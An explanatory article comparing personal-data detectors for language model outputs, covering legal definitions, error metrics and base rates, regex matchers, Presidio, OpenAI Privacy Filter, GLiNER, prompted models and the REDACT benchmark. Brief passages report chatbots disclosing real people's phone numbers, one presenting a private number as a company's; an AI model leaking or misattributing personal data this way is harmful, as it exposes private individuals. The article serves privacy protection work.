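# Detecting personal data in language model outputs: pattern matchers and learned detectors compared

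## Personal data in model outputs and how detection errors are counted

Personal data detection is the automatic marking of information about real people in text. It is now also used on the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because their answers can contain real people's names, phone numbers, addresses and account numbers. Many companies that run these models check the output with a detector, a program that marks where personal data occurs and usually its type. Pattern matchers use hand-written rules, learned detectors use a trained model, and hybrid detectors use both. An output filter is a detector that checks a model's answer before it reaches the reader or the next program, with a rule to mask, block or log what it finds.

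A detector can miss personal data or flag something harmless. Counting either error requires first deciding what qualifies as personal data, and a string's appearance is not enough to decide that.

### What counts as personal data

The most widely cited legal definition of personal data is in Article 4(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. The person may be identifiable directly or indirectly, through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, economic, cultural or social identity. This wording looks likely to stay for now. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that the member states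 want to keep it as they enter negotiations over a package of changes to the EU's digital laws.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, explained both halves of the definition in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a version for public consultation. Information can relate to a person by its content, as a medical record does; by its purpose, as when officials use the value of a house to set the owner's taxes; or by its effect, as when location data collected to plan taxi routes also reveals when a driver takes a break. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently, and does not require a name. The board gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a suit has a dog. Details like these, which identify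 nobody alone but may do so together, are called quasi-identifiers.

Under the EDPB's interpretation, the same information can also be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may be able to identify the patients in extracts from its records when an independent research institute cannot. This makes test data hard to label, because the label is attached to the text, but whether the text is legally personal data depends partly on what the reader knows or can find out.

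In the United States, and in software generally, the usual term is personally identifiable information, or PII. *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), the standard account for federal agencies, defines PII as information about an individual that an agency maintains, including anything that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity" and anything else that is "linked or linkable to an individual". A passport number distinguishes a person, and a log of user actions can trace what a person did. A list of credit scores alone does neither, though it may become identifying when combined with ages, addresses and genders.

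Both definitions depend on how information relates to a person, which a string of characters does not show by itself. A company's switchboard number relates mainly to the company, while a named employee's direct line relates to the employee, but the two numbers look the same. McCallister and colleagues list business numbers as examples of PII, but say that a directory of staff names and work numbers that an organisation publishes so people can call does not need to be kept confidential. Even within one document, then, whether something is personal data and whether a filter should hide it are separate questions.

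A model writing a detective story may give its hero a correctly formatted house number, street and postcode that relate to no natural person, unless the address happens to be someone's home. A prime minister, by contrast, is plainly an identified natural person, and Article 4(1) has no exception for fame. But the labelling rules in *propella-1* (2026), a system for annotating training documents, count a text as free of PII when it names only public figures and officials. If a detector marks politicians' names in a news summary, those marks are therefore correct under Article 4(1) but false alarms under the *propella-1* rules.

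The form of a number does not reliably show what it is. Under the labelling instructions in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" contains no credit card number, because the text presents the digits as an order number, even though they have exactly the form of a card number. Names on web pages are also ambiguous. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of data exposed through links in text messages, points out that a name on a page may identify the user, belong to public company information or have nothing to do with either. The researchers used a language model to propose candidates and then checked them by hand.

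### How personal data gets into an output

A model may have been trained on the personal data it outputs. Memorization is the model's ability to reproduce a string because the string was in its training text, and extraction is getting the model to reproduce that string, by chance or on purpose.

A more ordinary source of personal data in outputs is the user's own prompt. When someone pastes in an email thread and asks for a summary, the summary repeats the names and numbers in the thread. This is often what the user wanted, which is one reason blocking every detected item makes a poor filter.

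Many chatbots also search the web, read files or call other programs while they answer, and anything in those sources can end up in the reply. In 2026, a Gizmodo reporter asked several chatbots for the reporter's own phone number. ChatGPT gave a real number that was several years out of date, apparently from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request, and warned that it could not verify whether the number was current. The number's age matters little in classifying it as personal data, since a former number can still relate to an identifiable person.

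Finally, a model can invent a string that happens to match a real person. This can easily happen with email addresses, because many combine a first name, a last name and a common provider. A correctly guessed address can expose its owner to unwanted mail just as a memorized one can. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave three open multilingual models people's names and asked for their email addresses. The rare correct answers were mostly gmail.com addresses that closely followed the name. When the prompt supplied strong enough cues, the models could also complete addresses absent from their training data, which memorization cannot explain.

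An outside observer often cannot establish how personal data got into a model's output. The OECD's incident record *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a user who asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. Nobody can tell from the digits alone whether the assistant recalled, retrieved or made up the number. The answer also presented the number as the company's, so a detector that exempts business numbers based on the surrounding words would have let it through. Context helps a detector only to the extent that it is accurate, and a language model may describe a number incorrectly.

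### Where detectors sit

Developers run detectors on training data to remove personal data before a model can learn it, on prompts to mask any that users send, and on model outputs.

Much of the published testing concerns the first two. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) evaluates detectors on the Pile, a public training corpus of 383 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers judged that detectors built on trained models were slightly more accurate than pattern matchers but too slow to use at that scale. On the prompt side, *CAMP* (2026) compares four existing masking approaches, all of which treat each turn of a conversation separately. One, PAPILLON, uses a model on the user's side to filter the query before it goes to a remote model. *PII-Bench* (2025) also tests detection in user prompts and examines which personal details the model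 needs to answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead examines output filtering directly, using four lightweight detectors to screen text that models generate, including their step-by-step reasoning.

Detector results from one position may not hold at another, because the text differs. Web pages have broken layouts and contact blocks. Prompts often contain the user's own details in hurried, informal writing. Model outputs tend to be tidy prose, and they include things that users seldom type, such as sample customer records, characters' addresses and dummy phone numbers in code. When Luo and colleagues asked their models simply to list personal email addresses, the results often included generic ones beginning with "info@" or "service@". A detector that rarely raises false alarms on prompts might raise many on such outputs, and testing it on prompts would not show this.

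### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

Suppose a chatbot writes 200 answers. Ten contain a total of 20 items of personal data, and the other 190 contain none. A detector marks 18 stretches of text. Fifteen are real items. The other three are false alarms, each in a different one of the 190 answers without personal data.

Recall is the share of real personal data that the detector finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The five it leaves unmarked are false negatives, or misses. Precision is the share of marked items that really are personal data, 15 of 18, or 83%; the remaining three are false positives. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

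F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector with perfect precision and 10% recall scores only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55. F1 is also symmetrical, so a detector with 75% precision and 83% recall would get the same score as the one in the example, even though it lets through fewer people's data. Anyone choosing an output filter therefore needs to know both precision and recall.

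The false positive rate is the share of texts without the personal data in question that the detector flags anyway, in this case 3 of 190, or 1.6%. It is easy to confuse with the complement of precision, which has a different denominator. That is the share of the detector's flags that are wrong, in this case 17%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little use here because most text is not personal data. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, built a Russian-language test set in which personal data makes up 19.6% of the characters. A program that marked nothing would have a character-level accuracy of 80.4% on this set.

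Some studies can supply only one of these measures. For *Personal Information Parroting*, annotators checked 1,750 detections by hand. Such a check measures a detector's precision but not its recall, which also requires reading the text the detector did not mark.

### Matching rules and averages

The example works only if everyone agrees on when a detector has found an item. Suppose the text reads "Please contact Maria Lopez Garcia" and the detector marks "Maria Lopez". The exact stretch of characters that a detector marks as one item is called a span, and this one leaves out the last word of the name.

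| Scoring rule | What counts | Recall here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span | Start and end must both agree | 0% |
| Token | Each word counts separately | 67% |
| Overlapping span | Any shared text is enough | 100% |
| Whole text | The text contains personal data and the detector flagged it | 100% |

Exact scoring is the harshest method. When a detector finds only part of a name, it counts both a miss for the full name and a false alarm for the partial one. Hsu and Berlin use exact scoring for their span results and also require the category to match. The strict score in *PII-Bench* goes further and requires the detector to identify whose data it has found. These rules penalize some harmless errors, such as including the "Dr" before a name. Overlap scoring allows those errors, but in this example it also gives full credit to a mask that leaves "Garcia" visible.

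Whole-text scoring suits a filter that blocks or logs an entire answer, but it can make the same run score higher or lower. If the 15 items found among the 200 answers lie in nine of the ten affected answers, recall by whole text is 90% instead of 75%. Precision falls from 83% to 75%, because nine of the twelve flagged answers contain personal data. Two published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same scoring rule.

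When a test covers several types of data, the score also depends on how it is averaged. A micro average pools all items and computes one score, while a macro average is the mean of the scores for each type. If a detector finds 99% of 900 email addresses and half of 100 passport numbers, its micro-averaged recall is 94% and its macro-averaged recall is about 75%. The micro average reflects the mix of items in the test, so it can hide a failure on a rare type whose exposure does more damage than a leaked email address. Hsu and Berlin report micro F1 for spans. *Safer Reasoning Traces* uses macro F1 and a risk-weighted F1, which treats some personal data as more serious than other data.

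### When personal data is rare

Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is how common personal data is in the text. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 outputs contain personal data, and that a detector, scored on whole outputs, has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 outputs with personal data and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct. If the false positive rate drops to 0.1%, there are about 100 false alarms, and about 49% of alarms are correct. Recall is still 95%, so the detector misses five outputs with personal data in both cases, and the number missed grows with traffic.

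In general, with r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the share of texts that contain personal data:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Precision is the share of all texts that the detector flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags at all. When recall is high and personal data is rare, precision reaches one half only if the false positive rate is roughly as low as the share of texts that contain personal data. If one output in a thousand contains personal data, a false positive rate of one in a hundred is about ten times too high to reach that precision.

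Personal data is usually far more common in test sets than in real traffic. In the test set that Minko and colleagues built, 79% of the examples contain personal data. Hsu and Berlin had a language model label 100,000 real conversations between users and chatbots, and it found phone numbers in 0.41% of them. That figure is only a rough guide to the base rate for outputs, because it covers one type of personal data and includes what the users typed. The table applies the formula to a detector with 95% recall.

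| Share of texts with the data in question | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 79% (test set of Minko and colleagues) | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.41% (phone numbers, Hsu and Berlin) | 28% | 80% |
| 0.1% (the worked example) | 9% | 49% |

The two detectors perform almost identically on the test set, but on real traffic one of them produces mostly false positives. High precision on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform once deployed. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided the test texts resemble real traffic, and anyone who can estimate how much of that traffic contains personal data can calculate precision from them.

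A false positive rate can also refer to either a single category of data or the whole filter. Hsu and Berlin set their thresholds so that at most 0.1% of conversations are wrongly flagged for each of twelve categories. If the errors fell on different conversations, a filter that acted on all twelve categories could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations. At that rate, about 7% of its alarms in the worked example would be correct.

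## How pattern matchers, trained models and hybrids find personal data

Suppose an online shop's chatbot sends a customer this answer:

> Order 7031184215 for Dana Whitlock will go to 18 Alder Street, Memphis, TN 38103. We charged card number 4111 1111 1111 1111. The courier will call 901-555-0143 on arrival.

Every detail is fictional. The shop wants its output filter to mask the name, address, card number and phone number but keep the order number. The order number may also be personal data, because the shop can link it to Whitlock, but the customer needs it to track the delivery.

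### Pattern matchers

A pattern matcher's main tool is the regular expression, a compact way of describing a set of strings. Microsoft's *Example 6*, a tutorial for the open-source detection toolkit Presidio, uses this one for US postal codes (ZIP codes):

`\b\d{5}(?:\-\d{4})?\b`

The `\b` at each end requires a word boundary, a point where a run of letters or digits starts or stops. `\d{5}` means exactly five digits. The question mark makes the part in parentheses, a hyphen followed by four more digits, optional. The expression matches 38103 and would also match 38103-2204. It does not match the first five digits of the order number, because a sixth digit follows where the boundary should be. But it matches any other free-standing five-digit number, such as the 12500 in "12500 units".

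Developers can reduce such false alarms by including surrounding text in the pattern. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for masking prompts. Its ZIP pattern requires a two-letter state code before the digits but masks only the digits. The pattern finds the 38103 after "TN" and ignores "12500 units", but it misses a ZIP code that stands alone in a table column.

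Phone patterns involve the same trade-off. The pattern in *redact-core 0.8.3*, a software library, requires at least one separator or a pair of parentheses so that it does not match digits inside card numbers and ISBNs. It finds 901-555-0143 and skips the ten-digit order number, but it would also skip 9015550143. Yashwant and colleagues make the separators optional, so their pattern finds the phone number written either way but probably also marks the order number.

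Checking each match against the numbering plan can remove some of these lookalikes. *Validators*, a documentation page for a tool built on regular expressions, describes a check that runs each candidate through a phone-number library. In North America, the three digits after the area code cannot begin with 0 or 1. The order number, read as 703-118-4215, breaks that rule, so the check should discard it, but an order number of 7032184215 would pass. The same tool rejects US social security numbers whose first three digits are 000, 666, or 900 and above.

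Card numbers contain a check of their own, because the last digit depends on all the others through the Luhn formula. The steps come from the PCI Security Standards Council's *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), a note by the card industry's security body:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add these values to the digits that were not doubled. The total must be divisible by 10.

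In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which contribute 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight digits are all 1s and contribute 8. The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the Luhn check. This does not show that a bank has issued the card or that the card is active.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit satisfies the Luhn check, so one in ten random 16-digit strings passes. Restricting the opening digits reduces these false matches. Cisco describes a card matcher that accepts 16-digit numbers only if they begin with 4, 51 to 55, or 6011. About 15% of random strings do, and a tenth of those pass the Luhn check, which leaves 1.5%. If a shop gave its orders random 16-digit numbers, about 15 in every thousand would still look like card numbers.

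The checksum also causes misses. Changing any single digit of a valid number makes it fail, so a strict matcher overlooks a real card number that a model has copied with one wrong digit. Pdftools, a software vendor, offers a relaxed mode that keeps failed numbers but lowers their score by 0.30, but it produces more false alarms on random digits. Hsu and Berlin label a number as a card number whenever the text presents it as one, even if it fails the checksum, so they count a strict matcher's rejections of such numbers as misses.

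### Context words and exclusion lists

Digits alone often don't show what a number is, so pattern matchers also check nearby words for clues. In Presidio, each pattern has a score between 0 and 1 that its author sets by hand. The ZIP pattern above has a score of 0.01. If a context word such as "zip" appears near the match, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises any result below 0.4 to 0.4. By default, it checks only the five words before a match, according to a copy of the documentation that Tessl hosts. The example has no such word before 38103, so the score stays at 0.01.

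Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule in the company's software for preventing data leaks, which uses a much wider window. The rule looks for 14 to 19 digits that match a card brand's pattern and pass the Luhn check. Its confidence is 85 if a keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters, and 65 otherwise. The whole example is shorter than 300 characters, so if the shop's order number had the right form, the words "card number" would give it the same confidence as the card number. The keyword list also includes "reference number" and "transaction number", which often introduce something other than a card. In both systems, context words can only raise the score, so the word "order" before a number does not lower it.

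Exclusion lists stop a detector from flagging strings that a developer has declared harmless. Microsoft's card rule skips reserved numbers that banks use for testing, so it should skip 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers widely use as a test number. Presidio accepts an allow list of exact strings or regular expressions, where the shop could enter its own customer service numbers.

Such lists can also cause misses. Yashwant and colleagues combined patterns with a trained model, which marked the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. They then added a short list of words and dropped any detected name that contained one of them. If matching against a list like this ignores capital letters, it also drops the name of a real person called Jack.

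Names are the main weakness of pattern matching. "Dana Whitlock" and "Alder Street" are both two capitalized words, and no regular expression can distinguish the person from the street. A word list finds only the names on it. Yashwant and colleagues solve this for one person per text. Their software takes that person's name from a line in the prompt, then searches for the full name and each of its parts. In their synthetic résumés, this found the applicants, but the pattern-only design missed every referee.

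Because a pattern matcher's rules are explicit, a developer can predict many of its errors without running a test. The matcher will miss unlisted names, addresses without a listed street word, and numbers in an unexpected format, such as a card number spelled out in words. It will also repeat a false alarm whenever the same string appears in the same surroundings.

### Trained taggers

A tagger is a trained model that gives every token a label. Developers train it on texts in which people or other models have marked the personal data, adjusting it until the correct labels get high probabilities. The labels depend on context as well as form. A tagger can mark "Dana Whitlock" even if that name wasn't in its training data, because a person's name is likely to appear in "for … will go to". It can also leave 7031184215 unmarked because the word "Order" comes before it.

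To turn token labels into spans, many taggers use a scheme called BIOES. B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end, S a span of a single token, and O everything outside. Treating each word as one token, part of the example looks like this:

| for | Dana | Whitlock | will | go | to | 18 | Alder | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-person | E-person | O | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

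OpenAI Privacy Filter is a tagger of this kind. OpenAI released it on April 22, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight categories: private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has B, I, E and S versions, and there is a single O class, so the model chooses among 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes for every token.

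Privacy Filter's developers first trained a model to generate text, then replaced its output layer with one that assigns labels. They also changed the model to use the words on both sides of each token. A text generator uses only the words to the left, since the words to the right do not exist yet. The words to the right matter in a sentence such as "4111 1111 1111 1111 is your order number", where the explanation comes after the digits.

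The model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numeric values that training adjusts, but it uses only 50 million of them for any one token. Each of its eight layers contains 128 small networks called experts, and only four of them process a given token. Within a layer, each token draws only on itself and the 128 tokens on either side. A table heading 500 tokens above a number can affect that number's label only indirectly, through information passed along over several layers.

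### How Viterbi decoding repairs broken spans

The simplest way to read a tagger's output is to take the most probable label for each token separately. This can break a span apart. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the street address, with all other labels at zero:

| Label | 18 | Alder | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any span | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Part of an address | 0.80 (B) | 0.45 (I) | 0.80 (E) |

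The most probable labels are B, O and E. A filter that followed them would mask "18" and "Street" but leave "Alder" visible. The sequence is also invalid, because after B the span must continue with I or finish with E.

Viterbi decoding instead picks the most probable valid sequence. B-O-E would score 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.352, but the rules exclude it. B-I-E scores 0.288 and O-O-O scores 0.022, so the decoder chooses B-I-E and masks the whole street address.

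Checking every sequence would take far too long, since 33 labels and the 29 words of the example give about 10⁴⁴ sequences. The Viterbi algorithm works from left to right and keeps, for each possible label of the current token, only the best path that ends there. Any worse path to the same label would remain worse, because both would continue in the same way. This reduces the work to about 30,000 comparisons.

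A valid sequence can still be wrong. Suppose the model is less certain and assigns a probability of 0.60 to the address labels for "18" and "Street" but only 0.20 to the one for "Alder". B-I-E scores 0.072 and O-O-O scores 0.128, so the decoder leaves the address unmarked. Choosing each label separately would at least have masked the house number.

Privacy Filter lets users adjust this balance. Six settings make it easier or harder for the decoder to stay outside a span, enter one, continue it, close it or move directly to another. In the uncertain case, multiplying the score by 0.7 for each step from O to O lowers O-O-O to 0.063, so the decoder masks the address. The same setting also makes the decoder more likely to mask harmless text. The actual decoder adds scores instead of multiplying probabilities, but the effect is the same.

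A tagger's errors depend on its training texts, and nobody can find them by inspecting a list of rules. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions. It may also mask public organizations, sample credentials and placeholders, or misplace the boundaries of a span when the layout is unusual.

The filter could easily mask the shop's order number as an account number, too. In a sample email on OpenAI's release page, it does this to a project's file number. It also masks a product launch date as a private date, although the model card reserves that category for dates that identify a private person.

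### Models that take category names as input

Privacy Filter's categories are fixed, and changing them requires further training. *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that takes the category names as part of its input. For the example, a developer would supply "person", "address", "card number" and "phone number" with the text.

GLiNER does not label individual tokens. It considers every run of up to 12 words as a possible span, which gives 282 candidates in the 29-word example. The model turns each category name into a list of numbers, a vector, and builds another vector for each candidate from its first and last words. It then compares every candidate with every category:

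score = σ(s · c)

Here s is the span's vector and c is the category's vector. Their product s · c is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions, and the function σ converts this product to a value between 0 and 1. With four categories, the example needs 1,128 scores, which the model can compute in parallel.

The program discards candidates that score 0.5 or less. It then keeps the highest-scoring span that remains, removes every other candidate that overlaps it, and repeats. Suppose "18 Alder Street" scores 0.9 as an address and "18 Alder Street, Memphis, TN 38103" scores 0.8. The program keeps the shorter span, and the city and ZIP code stay visible unless they also score well on their own. Addresses longer than 12 words cannot fit into a single span.

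Because categories are ordinary words, the shop could add "order number" to the list and leave whatever the model assigns to it unmasked. The model could then label an order number correctly instead of having to choose between "phone number" and no category. But how the model applies a category name depends on its training examples. Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on about 45,000 passages in which ChatGPT had marked 13,000 types of entity. If "account number" included customer numbers in those passages, it may include them in the shop's filter as well.

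### Prompted language models

A general language model can detect personal data without special training. A developer writes an instruction that describes what to find, adds the text, and asks for the result in a set format. The instruction can be quite specific. For example, the developer can tell the model to keep order numbers and the names of public officials. This is the only design here that lets a developer change what counts as personal data by rewriting a sentence.

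The model returns text, and a program must match that text to positions in the original. Privacy Filter's developers tried two formats when they used a GPT-5 model to label training data. One was JSON, a standard format for structured data, with the position of each span. The other was a copy of the text with tags around the personal data. Language models process tokens, not characters, so the positions they give in JSON may be wrong. A tagged copy may differ from the original. If the model returns only the values, it may drop the spaces from the example's card number and write 4111111111111111, and a search for that string in the original then finds nothing.

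A prompted model can also miss personal data because its answer is badly formatted. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to return JSON for 560 deliberately messy texts. A program could not parse the answers for 14 of them (2.5%), so every item in those texts went undetected. A filter needs a rule for whether to pass or block a text when this happens, since passing it can leak personal data and blocking it may withhold a harmless answer.

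Zafar and Nowaczyk also found that the model often confused types, for instance labelling card numbers as social security numbers. This does no harm if the filter masks both types, but if it blocks one and only logs the other, the wrong label leads to the wrong action. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but as long as the answer is free text, a program still has to parse and locate it.

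### Hybrids and how Presidio combines scores

Hybrids use patterns to find formatted identifiers and a trained model to find names. Presidio is the best-known example. Microsoft engineers built it, although Microsoft said it was not an official product. A community project called Data Privacy Stack now maintains it.

Presidio consists of many small detectors called recognizers, one for each type of data or national format. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* shows how they work together:

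1. A language-processing library, by default spaCy, splits the text into words and runs its own tagger for names and places.
2. Each recognizer returns the spans it has found, with a type and a score. The recognizer for names takes its results from spaCy's tagger.
3. Presidio raises the scores of spans that have context words nearby.
4. It removes duplicates, including any span that lies inside a higher-scoring span of the same type.
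5. It drops spans that score below a threshold, which is 0 unless the user changes it.
6. It removes anything on the allow list.

Presidio's threshold determines whether it reports the order number as a driver's licence. One of its patterns for US licences matches any number of 6 to 14 digits, or of 16, with a score of 0.01. The default threshold of 0 keeps this match, and any threshold above 0.01 removes it. But "driver" is a context word for licences, so in "Your driver has order 7031184215" the score rises to 0.4, and the match passes any threshold up to 0.4.

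Raising the threshold further can also make Presidio miss real personal data. An example configuration from NVIDIA runs Presidio on both the user's input and the model's output with a threshold of 0.6, which would exclude a ZIP code that reaches only 0.4 with the help of context. Presidio's scores are not probabilities, and a 0.4 from one recognizer may not be as reliable as a 0.4 from another. A match that passes the Luhn check gets the maximum score of 1 regardless of the surrounding words, so a 16-digit order number that passes by chance is almost impossible to remove with a threshold.

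Step 4 compares only spans of the same type, so Presidio can return the same digits as both a phone number and a driver's licence. The masking program must then choose between them. Yashwant and colleagues use a simpler rule in their own designs. They sort all spans by start position, put longer ones first, and skip any that overlap a span already chosen.

A hybrid covers more types of personal data than either method alone, but it does not check every item with both methods. In Presidio's usual set-up, only spaCy's tagger looks for names, so if the tagger misses the name Dana Whitlock, the patterns will not catch it. Zafar and Nowaczyk tested spaCy alone and Presidio with spaCy inside it, and the two found exactly the same share of names and places. False alarms add up in a hybrid because any of its recognizers can produce one.

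### Auditing and adapting the designs

Presidio can attach a record to each match with the recognizer's name, the regular expression, the original score and the result of any checksum. If the shop's filter wrongly masks an order number, a developer can see from the record that the driver's licence pattern matched it, and turn that recognizer off. For names, the record shows little more than that spaCy's tagger found them.

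Privacy Filter and GLiNER produce scores but no rules that a person can inspect or edit, so developers can learn how these models behave only by testing them on many texts. A prompted model can explain its answer in words, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what caused the answer.

Each design is adapted in a different way. Pattern matchers need new rules for each country. Yashwant and colleagues wrote theirs for US formats and note that an Indian project would need patterns for Indian phone and identity numbers. GLiNER can be adapted in minutes with new category names, and a prompted model with a new instruction, but each change needs a new test. Privacy Filter needs labelled examples and more training, although users can adjust the balance between misses and false alarms in the decoder without retraining.

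### Speed and memory

Hsu and Berlin measured the computing resources used by their own tagger, Privacy Filter and two models from the GLiNER family. They used 600 real chatbot conversations, split evenly among short, medium and long ones, and a single NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor.

| Model | Parameters | Peak memory (GiB) | Median time per text (ms) | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
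| Hsu and Berlin's tagger | 141 million | 0.33 | 19.9 | 59.65 |
| Fastino GLiNER2 | 307 million | 5.77 | 26.6 | 30.78 |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 445 million | 11.03 | 76.5 | 13.43 |
| Privacy Filter | 1.4 billion (50 million active) | 6.25 | 173.9 | 6.05 |

The times are for one text at a time, and the last column is for batches of eight. At these rates, Hsu and Berlin's tagger would process a million texts in about 4.7 hours and Privacy Filter in about 46 hours. The fastest model's developers made the comparison, and other hardware or software could change the differences in speed.

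Privacy Filter is the slowest even though it has the fewest active parameters, so active parameter count is a poor guide to speed. The processor must also hold all 1.4 billion of its parameters (1.5 billion according to OpenAI) in memory, whichever experts a token uses. The popular GLiNER models process the category names again with every text, so longer lists and descriptions slow them down. *GLiNER Guard* offers a version that processes the names once and stores the result.

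Pattern matchers are much faster. Yashwant and colleagues timed their four designs on an ordinary workstation without a graphics processor, using résumés of about 520 characters. The pattern-only design took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per résumé, and Presidio took 37.59. Using Presidio only for names, with patterns for everything else, took 30.23 milliseconds. Replacing Presidio with just spaCy's name tagger, alongside the same patterns, took 13.48. Much of Presidio's time therefore goes into language processing that isn't needed to find names. These times are not comparable with those in the table because the texts and hardware differ.

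Even the slowest of the four adds little delay to a single chatbot answer. Yashwant and colleagues compared the times with a median of 9.12 seconds for a language model call, to which Presidio would add 0.41%. Presidio also took about five seconds to load, while the patterns took less than a millisecond. A service that runs continuously has this delay only once, but one that starts a new process for each burst of traffic has it every time.

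Prompted models take the most computation, because they generate their answer one token at a time. Zafar and Nowaczyk describe theirs as orders of magnitude slower than spaCy and Presidio. If the model runs on another company's servers, the filter has to send the personal data there to check it.

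## Benchmarks on synthetic text

Most tests of personal data detectors use text about invented people. Publishing a test set with real names and account numbers would expose their owners, and labelling real text by hand is slow and expensive. Ferrara's *PrivacyBench, the open benchmark for end-to-end de-identification* describes a common alternative in which the program that generates the text first receives each character's name, email address and other details. That list then serves as the answer key.

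The answer key is exact only for the personal details it lists. Generated text can also mention a colleague or supplier whom nobody planned to include, and if a detector marks that name, the test counts it as a false alarm. Tests differ widely in which details they list, and this affects the scores more than one might expect.

### REDACT

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow built a test to find out which kinds of text make detectors fail. It has 13,427 records and 324,078 labelled items of 51 types in 25 languages. The researchers varied nine properties, including language, format, length and how close together the items are. Covering every combination would take 10,886,400 records, so they planned the set to include every pair of values, such as Thai with a log file, at least once. After quality filtering, 98.2% of the pairs remained.

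A language model wrote each record and listed the personal data in it, and a program then located each listed string in the text. Two annotators checked 510 of the labels and agreed with the assigned type 99.1% of the time. A separate audit of 25 full records found that fewer than 3.3% of items of personal data lacked a label.

Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. Two of the detectors, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, were general language models given a written instruction. Newer models have since replaced both. The main score counts a match when a detector's mark overlaps a listed item and has the same type.

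| Detector | F1, overlap | F1, exact span | Macro F1 | Recall, most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 | 77% |

Privacy Filter falls behind GLiNER when spans must match exactly. It has only eight categories, so one of its address spans may cover a street and a city that REDACT lists separately. Its macro F1 is probably so low because it has no category for many of the 51 types.

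The highest sensitivity tier covers health, allergies, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, party politics, union membership, crime and dates of birth. Names, passport numbers and card numbers are in the middle tier, and details such as a city or job title are in the lowest. Presidio found 23% of the items in the lowest tier and 7% in the highest, while the other four detectors all had their best recall in the highest tier. Privacy Filter's 57% in that tier is hard to interpret because Vats and colleagues attribute much of it to broad labels for IDs and accounts, but the benchmark's rules put account numbers in the middle tier.

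The benchmark also records how completely each item appears in the text. Presidio found 23% of complete items, such as "John Smith", but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Presidio found 7% of items in the "obfuscated" group, such as "[NAME]", and the language models did worse on this group than on partial items.

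### How much of the gap comes from the test

Presidio's recall on sensitive data is low largely because it lacks many of the relevant types. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists 12 international types and a range of national identifiers. One type covers nationality, religion and political groups, and another covers dates. None covers illnesses, allergies, sexual orientation, union membership or crimes, or the passwords, job titles and marital status that REDACT also counts. A detector scores zero on any type it does not have. Language also affects recall, because each Presidio recognizer supports one language, according to Microsoft, and only 40 of the 1,000 records are in English.

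*Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs* (2026), an Amazon Web Services (AWS) post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, measures how large the effect of coverage can be. It compares nine detectors built on language models, including Privacy Filter, on 49,365 records from five public corpora, and scores each detector only on types that both the detector and the corpus define. With exact span matching, F1 ranged from 0.749 for Amazon's Nova Lite 2 to 0.831 for Mistral Large 3, and Privacy Filter scored 0.807.

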